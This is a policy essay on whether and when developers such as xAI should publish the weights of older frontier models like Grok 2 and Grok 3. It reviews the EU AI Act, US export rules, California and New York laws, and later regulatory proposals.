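The usual objection to restraint by a single company is that another company will probably publish an equally capable model. Once Moonshot or Z.ai does, an American developer that keeps waiting protects nobody. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies run the powerful models and can control how people use them, and that publishing K3's weights would completely change this. He also expected many benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

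The objection is right about xAI, whose Grok 2 and Grok 3 had early open-weight rivals. It is weaker for a leading developer. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, any attacker could have used it before open-source maintainers had repaired much. Keeping the weights private gave maintainers until rivals caught up, though Anthropic couldn't extend that time.

### The policy argument

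People who campaign for open models mostly care about current ones. In July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology leaders including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signed a letter against curbs. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). If such companies lost access to a Chinese model like Kimi K3, a year-old Grok would be little use to them.

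Meta's experience supports that complaint. It kept Muse Spark closed from April to October 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* pointed out that when Meta published a version, three Chinese open-weight models scored higher on a coding test. Old models can still interest researchers, as Grok 2 interested Raschka, but that doesn't give a start-up a reason to choose one.

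Others think the weights of dangerous models should never be published. Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They wanted governments to track advanced chips and developers to secure the weights of models that terrorists could misuse. Wang has since overseen Meta's publication of Muse Spark Open. That is consistent with the proposal if Meta is right that the model isn't dangerous, since the proposal covered only models that could help cause a catastrophe.

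Critics reply that permanent secrecy would be both oppressive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people can misuse AI. But it points out that nuclear controls needed treaties, inspectors and even military force, and worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equally firm bottleneck, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more at almost no cost.

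Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a position between these. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) he said he had never sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants safety tests to be mandatory for both open and closed models before release, which amounts to a capability trigger. People accused him of protecting his business, and a testing rule might well burden his smaller rivals more than Anthropic. Still, under his rule a company could publish a safe model on its first day, and would have no reason to wait until a newer model replaced it.

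Toner is the best-known defender of delay as a compromise. She reports that many supporters of strict controls, when pressed, want only a year or two before open release. But she is defending the lag between the leading models and open models from all developers, which no single company sets. A company that adopts a one-generation rule adds to that lag only while it is ahead, and its contribution ends on a date that doesn't depend on what defenders have done.

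### The European Union

No major AI law sets a release delay, but several laws treat a model differently according to how much computation its developer used, what licence it carries, or how good the open alternatives are.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It requires providers to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

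Grok 2 fails the first condition because its licence is restrictive, and the second because its training used too much computation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that was ten times the computation of Grok 2, as Musk said, Grok 2 took about 3.5 × 10²⁵, which is three and a half times the threshold. These figures are rough, but the Grok 2 estimate would have to be more than 3.5 times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

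The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. xAI offered Grok 2 as a service in 2024 but published the weights three weeks after the 2025 cut-off. The later deadline probably still applies, because the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its life. Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, so ordinary fine-tuning of Grok 2 doesn't transfer xAI's duties to the user.

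Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's voluntary code of practice, and xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter. In effect, signatories must guard a model's weights until anyone can download the weights of a more capable one.

Under the computation threshold, models with similar capabilities can face different duties. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 score about the same on Epoch's index, but the heavier duties would apply only to Grok 3 because DeepSeek-R1 falls below the threshold. Such cases will become more common as developers need less computation to reach a given capability.

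### The United States

The Biden administration also tied its export controls to open models. Its January 2025 rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required licences to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, so the controls would have loosened each time open models improved. The rule didn't apply to published weights, because American export rules generally don't cover published information.

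Whether the rule covered Grok 3 would have depended on how models were compared. By Epoch's scores, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 was already slightly ahead when Grok 3 launched, so the rule might never have covered it. No open-weight model came close in training computation, so by that measure the rule would have covered Grok 3 until xAI published its weights. The question never arose, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply.

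The federal government has since reviewed new frontier models under a voluntary process. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If that is right, officials may examine a model while its developer can still switch it off, but not when the developer is about to lose that ability by publishing the weights. Officials relied on that ability in June 2026, when an export-control directive cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

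California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That excludes Grok 2 and includes Grok 3, which Epoch once estimated was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶. Stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold xAI exceeds as part of SpaceX. It must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessment, by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

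Publishing Grok 3's weights probably wouldn't require a new report of this kind, though the law can be read either way. Its definition of deploying includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which downloadable weights would allow for the first time. But Grok 3 isn't new, and xAI wouldn't be substantially modifying it if it published the version it has been running.

xAI's duty to follow its own framework matters more. In June 2026 it promised to make models available only if it had judged the risks acceptable. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so publishing Grok 3 without that judgement could in principle be costly.

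New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same computation threshold and mostly similar duties. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which could have stopped the release of a dangerous old model.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Grok 2 | Grok 3, if xAI published it |
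|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |
| US export rule of January 2025, rescinded | Closed, more than 10²⁶ operations, and not weaker than the best open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered once published |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Covered, but probably no new report |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Probably as in California |

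### Proposals since October 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wants mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the companies, and independent tests, and would let the government block models that testers judge unsafe. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest model to develop the next one. This would also be a fixed delay, but it would apply to the developer's own use of a model and is meant to keep people in charge of AI research.

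The power to block a model would affect old weights only if lawmakers counted their publication as a new release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that companies voluntarily submit frontier models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. His proposal left a similar question open, because a flagship that counts as a frontier model at launch may not count as one a year later, when its developer publishes the weights.

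Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further, banning AI too powerful for people to control. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limiting how capable such systems become relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The article also reported that lawmakers were negotiating to add three bills tightening export restrictions on advanced technology, including AI chips, to defence legislation due by the end of the year. Chip controls could slow Chinese developers, but they would leave xAI free to publish Grok 3 whenever it chose.
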